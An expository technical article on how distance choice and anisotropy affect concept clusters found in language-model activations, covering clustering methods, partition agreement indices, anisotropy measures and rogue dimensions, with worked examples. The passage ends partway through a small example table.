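# Anisotropy, distance choice and the clusters found in language-model activations

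## Activations, concept clusters and three ways to measure distance

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model holds a list of numbers for it, called the token's activation at that layer. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the list has 2,880 entries. The layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the same word gets different activations in different sentences. For example, "fan" has a different activation in a sentence about a pop singer than in a sentence about a hot room.

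An activation is a list of numbers that defines a point in a space with one axis for each number. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained model computes internally, collect many activations and group the ones that lie close together into clusters. They then read the tokens in each cluster and give it a name, such as "places in Germany" or "superlative adjectives". If the grouping is sound, the name describes a concept that the model represents. This method appeals to researchers because they don't have to decide beforehand which concepts to look for.

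Researchers use at least three definitions of distance between activations. Each is reasonable, but they can put the same token in different clusters, largely because activations are anisotropic (they spread unevenly over the directions of the space).

### From text to named clusters

In a clustering study, researchers run a body of text through the model and store the activations at one layer. They then choose a distance, an algorithm and usually the number of clusters, K. The algorithm returns a partition, which assigns each activation to exactly one cluster. Finally, someone looks at the tokens in each cluster and labels it.

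Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) did this for BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, and later studies copied their procedure. They began with 250,000 sentences of news text, about 5 million tokens. Their algorithm needs about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 activations, so they cut the set to about 210,000 tokens by dropping words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and function words such as "the" and "of". The resulting concepts therefore come from fairly rare words. When BERT's tokenizer split a word into pieces, they averaged the activations of the pieces.

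They used agglomerative hierarchical clustering, which starts with each activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges pairs of clusters until K remain. They used squared Euclidean distance and chose each merge by Ward's criterion. They could not choose K reliably with the elbow method or the silhouette score, two standard aids, so they set it to 1,000 by trial. They wanted to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five distinct words.

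Three annotators judged whether each of 279 clusters, drawn at random from the 1,000 last-layer clusters and shown with their source sentences, was meaningful. They accepted 243, or 87%. Their agreement was decent (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and they produced 174 distinct labels, 152 of them about meaning. Some of the clusters are finer than anything in a standard tag set. One contained decimal numbers used as percentages, while its neighbour in the merge tree contained decimal numbers used for sums of money. Another grouped "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", which Dalvi and colleagues traced to gender associations in BERT's training data.

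The 87% was measured against a low bar, since the annotators could accept a cluster for any shared property, including spelling. It also applies to only one distance, and a different distance might well produce a different partition that people find just as readable. An automatic comparison in the same study was stricter, because a cluster matched a ready-made category only if 90% of its tokens carried that category. By that rule, 30% of the clusters matched a part-of-speech tag and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters, while no other family of categories exceeded 10%. When the researchers merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, the share of clusters matching a tag rose from 30% to 50%. Part of the gap between these figures and 87% comes from the annotators' more lenient standard, and part is presumably the new concepts that the study was looking for.

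Dalvi and colleagues tried to add new tokens to the finished clusters by putting each one in the cluster with the nearest centre. This worked poorly because the nearest-centre rule did not match the clusters that the procedure had found. They blamed the clusters' irregular shapes and trained a classifier instead. They may be right, but agglomerative clustering also never revisits a merge, so a token can end up nearer to another cluster's centre than to its own even when the clusters are regular in shape.

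Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, kept the distance, criterion and classifier, used 400 or 600 clusters, extended the method to Llama-2, and had ChatGPT write the explanations. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) still uses the procedure as its baseline, with K = 400. Other papers have changed parts of it. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) replaces the merging, which scales badly, with a learned list of reference vectors and assigns each encoded activation to the nearest one. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) clusters the internal vectors of a robot-control model by Euclidean distance and notes that no single distance suits all layers.

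### The three distances

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, seen from the origin:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

It runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). Length drops out completely, so doubling every number in an activation changes nothing.

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}$$

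Here length matters, and so does the scale of each coordinate. A coordinate with values in the hundreds will dominate one with values around 1.

Mahalanobis distance corrects for how the data are spread:

$$d_M(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-y)}$$

The matrix Σ is the covariance of the data, which measures how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Its inverse shrinks differences along directions in which the data vary a lot and magnifies differences along directions in which they hardly vary. This distance is also called whitened distance because it equals the Euclidean distance after whitening, a linear transformation that gives the data zero mean, unit variance in every direction and no correlations.

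These definitions can give different answers for just three points in the plane. Let A = (1, 0), B = (10, 10) and C = (1, 2), and consider whether A is closer to B or to C. The whitened distance also depends on the data set the points come from. Suppose this is a long, thin cloud with a standard deviation of 10 along the diagonal direction (1, 1) and 0.5 perpendicular to it.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A is nearer to |
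|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity (higher is closer) | 0.71 | 0.45 | B |
| Euclidean distance | 13.5 | 2 | C |
| Whitened distance, for the thin cloud | 1.95 | 2.83 | B |

B is far from A in Euclidean distance, but the angle between them is only 45 degrees, compared with 63 degrees between A and C. In the thin cloud, B is also closer to A than C is after whitening, because the line from A to B runs almost exactly along the direction in which the cloud varies most. If the cloud is round, whitened distance agrees with Euclidean distance, and C is the closer point. The three measures can disagree without any of them being wrong, because each defines closeness differently.

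Cosine and Euclidean distance always agree about which neighbour is nearer when all the vectors have length 1. Schubert, Lang and Feher (2021), in *Accelerating Spherical k-Means*, show that the squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors equals 2 − 2 cos(x, y). When A, B and C are scaled to unit length, the Euclidean distance is 0.77 from A to B and 1.05 from A to C, so B is nearer to A under both measures. A published clustering study that reports Euclidean distance has therefore in effect used cosine if it first scaled its vectors to unit length.

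Euclidean and cosine distance can also give different results on real activations, though they don't always. Yunus, Clavel and Pelachaud (2022), in *Representation Learning of Image Schema*, studied 25 patterns of reasoning, such as CONTAINER and NEAR, that an algorithm had assigned to phrases in a large collection of sentences. They averaged the BERT vectors for each pattern and checked how often a vector lay nearest to the average of its own pattern. When they represented each phrase by the mean of its words, the F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.439 with Euclidean distance and 0.526 with cosine. When they kept the same model and tagging algorithm but used only the one word that carried the pattern, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.627 with Euclidean distance and 0.619 with cosine.

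### Algorithms and the distance inside each

Some clustering algorithms accept any distance, but most of the common ones have a specific distance built in, so readers can often tell which distance was used from the algorithm named in the methods section.

The k-means algorithm starts with K centres, assigns every activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It assumes Euclidean distance because it is designed to minimise the sum of squared Euclidean distances from activations to their centres. It also assigns every activation to a cluster, whether or not the data form clumps. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of reasoning sentences from gpt-oss-20b, k-means sorted all the sampled sentence vectors into 12 clusters, while HDBSCAN, which can leave points unassigned, labelled 77.1%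 of them as noise.

Spherical k-means, the cosine version of k-means, scales every activation to length 1, assigns each to the centre with the highest cosine similarity, and rescales each centre to length 1 after averaging. Schubert and colleagues note that the borders between its clusters must then pass through the origin, whereas k-means can put a border anywhere. Shifting all the activations away from the origin by the same vector therefore leaves the best k-means partition unchanged but can change the best spherical one.

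Ward's criterion makes the cost of a merge equal to the increase it causes in the total squared Euclidean distance from activations to their cluster centres. For clusters P and Q with centres μ_P and μ_Q, *ELKI* (2019), the manual of a data-analysis library, gives the cost as

$$\frac{|P|\,|Q|}{|P|+|Q|}\,\lVert \mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2$$

so Ward's criterion assumes squared Euclidean distance. The factor in front depends on size. Two single activations at distance d cost d²/2 to merge, and two clusters of 100 with their centres the same distance apart cost 50d², which is why the method tends to absorb small clusters before it joins large ones.

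In *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, Murtagh and Legendre (2011) found that two functions in the statistics language R, both presented as Ward's method, gave different results on the same input. One of them required squared distances as input and could build a very different tree from unsquared ones. So the term "Ward clustering" in a paper does not fully specify the computation.

None of the three uses the whitened distance by default. To use it, researchers whiten the activations and then run k-means or Ward's method as usual.

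### Measuring how far two partitions agree

Suppose two distances have produced two partitions of the same tokens. One cannot simply count the tokens with the same cluster number, since the numbering is arbitrary. The usual way out is to count pairs of tokens. Take S as the number of pairs that share a cluster in both partitions, P as the number that share one in the first, Q as the number that share one in the second, and N as the number of all pairs. If the cluster sizes stayed fixed and the tokens fell into them at random, one would expect E = PQ/N pairs to share a cluster in both. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is

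$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(P+Q)-E}$$

which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The older Rand index, the plain share of pairs on which two partitions agree, lacks the correction, and *Comparing high dimensional partitions, with the Coclustering Adjusted Rand Index* (2017) points out that random partitions can score close to 1 on it.

Here is a case with 100 tokens and two clusters in each partition.

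| | Second partition, cluster 1 | Second partition, cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First partition, cluster 1 | 40 | 10 |
| First partition, cluster 2 | 10 | 40 |

The partitions agree on 80 of the 100 tokens. A cell with 40 tokens contains 780 pairs and a cell with 10 contains 45, so S = 780 + 45 + 45 + 780 = 1,650. Each partition has two clusters of 50, with 1,225 pairs each, so P and Q are both 2,450. There are 4,950 pairs in all, so E is about 1,213. The ARI is (1,650 − 1,213) / (2,450 − 1,213), or 0.35. The index subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and with two equal clusters, random assignment would already match on about half the tokens.

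Normalised mutual information (NMI) asks how much knowing a token's cluster in one partition tells about its cluster in the other. Write p_ij for the share of tokens in cluster i of the first partition and cluster j of the second, and p_i and q_j for the shares in each cluster separately. Then

$$I=\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,q_j},\qquad \mathrm{NMI}=\frac{I}{\tfrac12(H_1+H_2)}$$

where H₁ = −Σ p_i ln p_i is the entropy of the first partition, H₂ is the same quantity for the second, and terms with p_ij = 0 count as zero. NMI runs from 0 to 1, and the table above gives 0.28.

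NMI tends to be higher for partitions with many clusters. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, consider an algorithm that puts every object in its own cluster. This partition contains no information, yet its mutual information with the true labels is as high as possible. Dividing by the entropies reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. For 100 tokens with two true groups of 50, putting each token in its own cluster gives an ARI of 0 but an NMI of 0.26, almost as high as for the partition that had 80 tokens right. Adjusted mutual information, a common correction, subtracts the value expected by chance. Jerdee and colleagues prefer a different correction, combined with division by the entropy of the true labels alone.

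*Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (2019) shows that large clusters mostly determine the value of ARI, since they contain most of the pairs. Two partitions could agree on a few huge clusters, disagree about hundreds of small ones and still have a high ARI, which is a problem when the small clusters are the interesting concepts.

Either index can also compare a partition with external labels. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the 12 clusters had an NMI of 0.131 with independent annotations of each sentence's role in the reasoning, across 20,366 sentences. The researchers concluded that they should refer to the clusters by number and not treat them as semantic categories.

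## Measuring anisotropy in a set of activations

Activations are isotropic when they spread evenly over all directions. They can be anisotropic in two ways. They can have a mean offset, where their average is so far from the origin that all the vectors point roughly the same way. They can also be elongated, with much more variance along some directions than others. Either can occur without the other, and most published measures respond to only one. Much of the argument over how anisotropic language models are comes from comparing measures of offset with measures of elongation.

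### Offset without elongation, and elongation without offset

Anisotropy can come entirely from a cloud's offset from the origin. For example, if a round cloud of points in the plane has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and is centred at (10, 0), all the points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, and the average cosine between two random points is about 0.99. Subtracting the mean removes this anisotropy because the points are spread evenly around their centre.

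A cloud centred at the origin can have a standard deviation of 10 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical. Each point is as likely as the one directly opposite it, so cosines near 1 and −1 cancel and the average cosine is 0. Yet 99% of the variance lies along the horizontal axis, and subtracting the mean doesn't change this because the mean is already 0.

The difference matters for clustering, because a pure offset affects only cosine, while unequal variance affects Euclidean distance as well.

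### The measures and what they respond to

Researchers most often report the average cosine similarity of random pairs of activations. Scale each activation to length 1 and call the result u. For two independent draws u and v,

$$\mathbb{E}[u\cdot v]=\mathbb{E}[u]\cdot\mathbb{E}[v]=\lVert \bar u\rVert^2$$

where ū is the average of all the unit vectors. The first step needs only independence. So the expected cosine is the squared length of the mean unit vector, which makes it a measure of offset and nothing else. It also has a reading as a share. The mean squared length of any set of vectors equals the squared length of their mean plus their total variance, and for unit vectors that sum is 1. An expected cosine of 0.6 therefore means that the shared component makes up 60% of the squared length of the normalised activations, on average.

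The identity also makes it unnecessary to sample pairs. The average cosine over all distinct pairs of N stored activations is exactly (N‖ū‖² − 1)/(N − 1), which takes one pass through the data to compute. In an isotropic cloud the average is 0, and single cosines have a standard deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. That is 0.036 for the 768 coordinates of BERT's base version and 0.019 for the 2,880 of gpt-oss-20b. A cosine of 0.2 between two random tokens is therefore far outside what an isotropic cloud would produce.

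The other common measures start from the covariance matrix Σ. Its calculation begins by subtracting the mean, so an offset can't affect them. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions, called principal components, along which the data are uncorrelated. Write λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d for the variances along them, a list called the spectrum. The participation ratio turns the list into an effective number of dimensions:

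$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio equals d, the number of dimensions, when the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 when a single direction contains all the variance. Computing it doesn't require the principal components, because the numerator is the square of the sum of the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix Σ, and the denominator is the sum of the squares of all its entries.

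Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, proposed a score from 0 to 1 based on the same spectrum. They rescale the list of variances to length √d and measure its distance from a list of d ones, which is what a perfectly even cloud would give. They divide this by the largest possible distance to get a defect δ, and then compute

$$\mathrm{IsoScore}=\frac{\left(d-\delta^2(d-\sqrt d)\right)^2-d}{d(d-1)}$$

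The formula is simpler than it looks. Expanding the squared distance gives δ²(d − √d) = d − √(d·PR), so the large bracket is just √(d·PR), and the whole expression reduces to

$$\mathrm{IsoScore}=\frac{\mathrm{PR}-1}{d-1}$$

Their worked examples fit this. For a cloud in the plane with variances 3 and 1, they report about 1.61 dimensions in use, and the participation ratio is 16/10 = 1.6. Readers can therefore convert a published IsoScore back into a participation ratio, which is easier to interpret.

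The top principal-component share, λ₁/Σλᵢ, is the fraction of the variance along the single most variable direction. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) uses this as its definition of anisotropy. Rogue-dimension dominance is similar but looks only at the model's own coordinates. It is the share of the total variance held by the coordinate with the largest variance:

$$\frac{\max_j \Sigma_{jj}}{\sum_j\Sigma_{jj}}$$

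The dominance, which is the largest share of total variance in any single coordinate, cannot exceed the top principal component's share. If the two shares are nearly equal, the elongation lies along one coordinate, but if the dominance is much smaller, the elongation runs diagonally across many coordinates. A coordinate with a huge mean and little variance adds to the offset but doesn't raise the dominance.

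The table compares the measures on normally distributed activations with four coordinates and principal variances of 16, 2, 1 and 1. The variances sum to 20 and their squares sum to 262, so the participation ratio is 20²/262 = 1.53. The table also gives values for the same cloud after a shift, the same cloud after a rotation, and a round cloud with the same total variance.

| Cloud | Expected cosine | Participation ratio | IsoScore | Top component share | Rogue-dimension dominance |
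|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variances 16, 2, 1, 1, centred at the origin | 0 | 1.53 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same, shifted by 40 along the fourth coordinate | 0.99 | 1.53 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The centred cloud, rotated so that each coordinate has variance 5 | 0 | 1.53 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Variances 5, 5, 5, 5, shifted by 40 | 0.99 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The shift moves the expected cosine from one end of its usual range to the other but doesn't change any other column. Readers can't tell the second row from the fourth if a paper reports only the average cosine, or the first from the second if it reports only IsoScore.

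A principal component's share measures elongation only if the mean is subtracted first. In the shifted cloud, the top direction of the raw vectors is roughly the direction of the mean and accounts for 99% of their squared length, whereas the top direction of the centred vectors accounts for 80% of the variance. The code behind a published figure may have skipped the centring, so this is worth checking.

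Sample size also matters. With N normally distributed activations, the estimated participation ratio comes out too low, by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{est}}}\approx\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

A perfectly round cloud in 2,880 dimensions would appear to have a participation ratio of 1,440 if the sample held 2,880 tokens. Rudman and colleagues recommend samples orders of magnitude larger than the number of dimensions. Samples that large are safe, but a strongly elongated cloud needs far fewer tokens. If the true participation ratio is 50, 5,000 tokens give an estimate within about 1%.

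### The first layer-by-layer measurements

The claim that language models have anisotropic activations comes largely from Ethayarajh (2019), *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*. He compared BERT-base and GPT-2, which have 12 layers each, and ELMo, an earlier recurrent network with two hidden layers. His text came from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, whose short sentences use the same words in different contexts. He left out words that occurred in fewer than five contexts, sampled 1,000 word representations from each layer, and computed the average cosine similarity within each sample.

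The average cosine between random words was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its letters without any context. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. It also generally rose with depth in ELMo and BERT, although BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last.

Ethayarajh described the vectors as lying in a narrow cone. This description fits GPT-2's last layer, but it fits the middle layers less well. With an average cosine of 0.6, the mean of the normalized activations has length 0.77, so a typical activation is about 39 degrees from the common direction. The average cosine depends only on the cloud's offset from the origin, so it can't be used to tell whether the cloud is elongated around its own centre. Nor can it be used to tell whether the offset is spread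 over many coordinates or comes from a few rogue dimensions.

Rudman and colleagues measured elongation by running the WikiText-2 corpus through BERT, DistilBERT (a compressed BERT), GPT and its successor GPT-2. All four had IsoScores below 0.18, which in 768 dimensions corresponds to a participation ratio below about 139. A score close to 0 means that one direction has nearly all the variance. The participation ratio is never below 1, so the paper's statement that GPT and GPT-2 don't use even one dimension evenly can't be literally true under its definition.

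The IsoScore results on depth differ from Ethayarajh's. IsoScore did not drop significantly from the early layers to the late ones, so by this measure deeper layers are no more anisotropic than shallow ones. The two findings are compatible because, in these models, the cloud's offset from the origin grows with depth relative to its spread, while its shape stays about equally uneven.

Rudman and colleagues raise a second objection. Using 250,000 random pairs, they found average cosines much closer to zero than earlier studies had, and they suspect that the earlier studies, some with only 1,000 pairs, suffered from sampling noise. This is hard to accept because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most 0.03, far too small to turn a value near zero into 0.6. Differences in the text, or in how the researchers picked the words, are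 more likely explanations. Rudman and colleagues' own data also contain a clear offset, with the entries of GPT-2's mean vector on WikiText-2 ranging from −32 to 198.

### Clusters that are rounder than the whole

A global measure treats all the activations as one cloud. Suppose the cloud consists of two round clusters in the plane, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 along both axes. The total variance is 101 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, so the participation ratio is 1.02, almost the minimum. Within each cluster it is 2, the maximum. All the elongation comes from the distance between the clusters, which is the kind of structure researchers use clustering to find.

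Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, were puzzled that BERT and similar models work so well when most of their vectors look nearly alike by cosine. They identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in the activations and concluded that isotropy exists in the space when it is viewed in the right way. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) summarises their result as local isotropy and suggests that transformers may already benefit from it.

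Cai and colleagues measured isotropy by cosine similarity, according to Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*. After a cluster's mean is subtracted from its members, the average cosine between them will be close to zero almost regardless of the cluster's shape, as with the elongated cloud at the origin. A low average cosine is therefore weak evidence that the cluster is round.

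Rajaee and Pilehvar used a different measure, the partition score. For a unit vector c, let Z(c) be the sum of exp(c·x) over all activations x. The score is the smallest Z(c) divided by the largest, where c ranges over the principal directions of the data. A value near 1 is meant to indicate isotropy. They took activations for sentences from the STS-Benchmark development set, grouped them with k-means, subtracted each cluster's mean from its members and computed the score. Each score computed this way is an average of five runs.

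| Treatment | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00005 | 0.000003 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |
| 1 cluster, centred | 0.010 | 0.015 | 2 × 10⁻²²⁰ |
| 3 clusters, each centred | 0.040 | 0.290 | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁶ |
| 9 clusters, each centred | 0.131 | 0.545 | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| 20 clusters, each centred | 0.262 | 0.603 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |

For BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, local centring raised the score by several orders of magnitude. Rajaee and Pilehvar call the two spaces almost isotropic, but that is too strong for BERT, which scored 0.262. GPT-2's space remained far from isotropic. When they plotted its activations after local centring, the points lay along a line through the origin. They noted that random pairs of points from such a cloud have an average cosine near zero, and suggested that this explains why Cai and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion.

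The partition score is also flawed, because it mixes offset, elongation and overall scale. For normally distributed data with zero mean, Z(c) is proportional to exp(λ/2), where λ is the variance along c. The score is then exp((λ_min − λ_max)/2), which is 0.0006 for the spectrum of 16, 2, 1 and 1. Halving every activation raises the score to 0.15, although the directions of the vectors and the shape of the cloud stay the same. GPT-2's extreme exponents may therefore reflect the size of its activations as much as their uneven spread. The formula also contradicts Rudman and colleagues' claim that the score is near 1 whenever the data have zero mean. It was near 1 in their simulations with small, equal variances, but the one-cluster row of the table also has zero mean, and its scores are 0.015 or lower.

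Local isotropy that increases with the number of clusters fits a continuous elongated cloud as well as it fits isolated round clusters. For example, suppose points fill a strip 20 units long and 1 unit wide, with no gaps. Cutting the strip into 20 squares produces 20 pieces that are perfectly isotropic by any covariance measure, although the data contain no clusters. An argument for isolated clusters therefore needs separate evidence of gaps.

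### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

The older explanation for the offset is that rare tokens cause it. During training, the loss repeatedly pushes the vectors of tokens that are almost never the right prediction in a consistent direction. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) argued that this makes the representations drift together. If this were the only cause, a model without rare tokens should be close to isotropic.

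Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this prediction on models that read characters or bytes, which have small vocabularies. They ran the WikiText-103 validation set through CharacterBERT, CANINE, MANTa-LM and ByT5 and computed the average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations in each layer. Every model had at least one clearly anisotropic layer. The models that both read and predict only characters or bytes had, if anything, higher averages than the others, which is a serious problem for the rare-word explanation.

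They then tested speech and image models. In all three speech models (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper), the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the vision transformers were also anisotropic in some layers, but MiT appeared isotropic and ViT had low average cosines throughout. Most of the convolutional image networks they tested were isotropic, with ResNet-50 as the exception.

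To find a cause, Godey and colleagues looked at attention, the step in which each token draws information from others. The model computes a query vector and a key vector for every token, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first draws on the second. They took an untrained transformer block, set up like BERT's, and added the same random vector to all its inputs. At every size of the added vector, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. Attention concentrated more on a few tokens as the vector got larger. In saved checkpoints of BERT, attention also became more concentrated as training went on, while the average query and average key in an attention head came to point in the same or opposite directions. They hypothesize that concentrated attention is useful and that a shared offset is a convenient way to get it. They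 acknowledge that these are correlations, and that they haven't shown that concentrated attention is impossible without anisotropy.

One of their conclusions looks like an artefact of measurement. For each model they correlated the average cosine in a layer with the length of that layer's mean activation. For several models, including GPT-2, HuBERT and CANINE-c, the rank correlation was not significant, and they concluded that anisotropy does not always go with a drift of the representations. But the expected cosine equals the squared length of the mean unit vector, so it can't be high without an offset relative to the length of the activations. The raw length of the mean is a poor guide to this. When the activations all have similar lengths, the expected cosine is roughly

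$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

where μ is the mean and tr Σ is the total variance. A layer with an offset of 10 and a total variance of 1 has an expected cosine of 0.99, while a layer with an offset of 20 and a total variance of 400 has 0.5. The second layer has the longer mean and the lower cosine. A missing correlation with raw length therefore doesn't show that the anisotropy has some other source.

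Machina and Mercer (2024) took the opposite side in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. Their counterexample is the larger models of the Pythia suite, a family of open language models, which they found to be isotropic. They were responding to the earlier workshop version of Godey and colleagues' work, which had put its title as a question, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023)

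The two sides differed in what they measured and where. Godey and colleagues' claim concerns the average cosine, and a model supports it if at least one of its layers is anisotropic. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) lists Machina and Mercer among the studies that analysed last-layer representations of the final token. A model with a large offset in its middle layers and none in its last would therefore support both papers. The 2026 paper more generally criticises earlier work for switching between representations and between measures without establishing how they relate, which seems fair.

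If "inherent" means that every transformer must be anisotropic, the large Pythia models are counterexamples at the layer Machina and Mercer examined, and MiT had already weakened the claim. These results don't refute the milder claim that transformers usually develop an offset somewhere. Attention can't be the only cause, since ELMo's recurrent layers also had an offset. Training settings may also contribute. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* found that effective rank, another count of the directions a set of vectors uses, depends strongly on batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training). Larger batches consistently raised it and lower weight decay reduced it substantially, without a consistent effect on performance. If the same holds for activations, two models with identical architectures could differ considerably in anisotropy.

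Newer work has shifted from whether anisotropy exists to whether it is harmful. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) points out that some earlier conclusions rest on brittle measures, and suggests that concentration along a few directions may help a model generalise by reducing the number of dimensions it effectively uses. The paper follows EuroBERT, SmolLM2 and the Pythia suite through their training checkpoints.

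BERT, GPT-2 and the speech models date from 2018 to 2022, so their values are a poor guide to a current open-weight model. Measuring a current model takes little compute, because one pass over the activations gives the mean, the mean unit vector and the covariance matrix. These three quantities are enough to compute every measure in the four-coordinate table. For gpt-oss-20b, the covariance matrix has 8.3 million entries and fits in about 33 megabytes. The measurement should use the same tokens as the clustering, because dropping frequent words, as Dalvi and colleagues did, leaves a different set of activations from the one the full text would produce.

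## Finding rogue dimensions and what they encode

In many models, one to three coordinates out of several hundred account for most of the anisotropy. Researchers call them rogue dimensions or outlier dimensions. An average cosine or a participation ratio doesn't identify them, because it describes the whole cloud of activations. Each rogue dimension has a mean or a variance so large that it dominates similarity scores, so a clustering algorithm may group tokens largely by their values on one coordinate. Finding these dimensions takes little compute, but researchers still disagree about what they do for the model.

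### Splitting cosine similarity by coordinate

A cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this to split the similarity of two activations x and y into contributions. Coordinate i contributes

$$c_i(x,y)=\frac{x_i\,y_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

One way to find rogue dimensions is to average each coordinate's contribution to the cosine similarity over many random pairs of tokens, then rank the coordinates by their averages. The averages add up to the expected cosine similarity, so dividing each one by that total gives the coordinate's share.

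The expected contribution of coordinate i is the square of the i-th entry of ū, the mean unit vector. Like the expected cosine, this ranking can therefore be computed without pairs, and it depends only on each coordinate's mean offset from zero. A coordinate whose values average to zero scores about zero, however much it varies.

Timkey and van Schijndel therefore added a removal test. They deleted the k coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosine of every pair from the remaining coordinates, and correlated the old similarities with the new. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in the original similarities that the remaining coordinates account for. The closer r² is to 0, the more the deleted coordinates determined which pairs looked similar.

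They ran random English Wikipedia articles through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They used inputs of 128 tokens and drew 500,000 random pairs from about 85,000 tokens. For comparison, they used Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector.

| Model and layer | Expected cosine | Top coordinate's share | r² after removing 1 | r² after removing 3 |
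|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 0.996 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

In XLNet's layer 11, one coordinate contributes over 99% of the expected cosine. In BERT's layer 11, removing one of the 768 coordinates destroys almost all of the original pattern of similarities. With five coordinates removed, the average cosine was at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model. Two occurrences of the same word also became clearly more similar than two random words, including in the late layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where they had not been before. Anyone clustering the raw vectors by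 cosine would have concluded that those layers no longer encoded word identity.

Some of the published figures need rechecking. In every layer of all four transformers, the r² values are the same to three decimals whether three or five coordinates are removed, although they differ for Word2Vec and GloVe. Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated the test with Euclidean distance, and the values for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine values in every layer. That looks like a copying error, and it's unclear which set is right. The BERT and GPT-2 values differ between the two distances, so they are safer to rely on.

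Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, applied the same decomposition to sentence vectors from XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. In layer 8, coordinate 588 contributed 0.77 of an expected cosine of 0.92. In a version of the model fine-tuned to produce good sentence vectors, this rogue dimension was weaker but still contributed 0.22 of an expected cosine of 0.35.

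### A large constant and a large variance

GPT-2's top coordinate in layer 12 supplies 76% of the expected cosine, but removing it leaves r² at 0.82. BERT's top coordinate in layer 11 supplies 88%, and removing it leaves r² at only 0.046. Timkey and van Schijndel's explanation is that a large but constant coordinate raises every similarity by about the same amount, whereas one that varies a lot from token to token changes which pairs are similar.

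In an invented example, three tokens have ordinary coordinates (1, 0) for "cat", (0.8, 0.6) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "July", and each also has a third, much larger coordinate.

| Third coordinate | Cosine of "cat" and "dog" | Cosine of "cat" and "July" | "cat" is nearer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 | "dog" |
| 10 for all three | 0.998 | 0.990 | "dog" |
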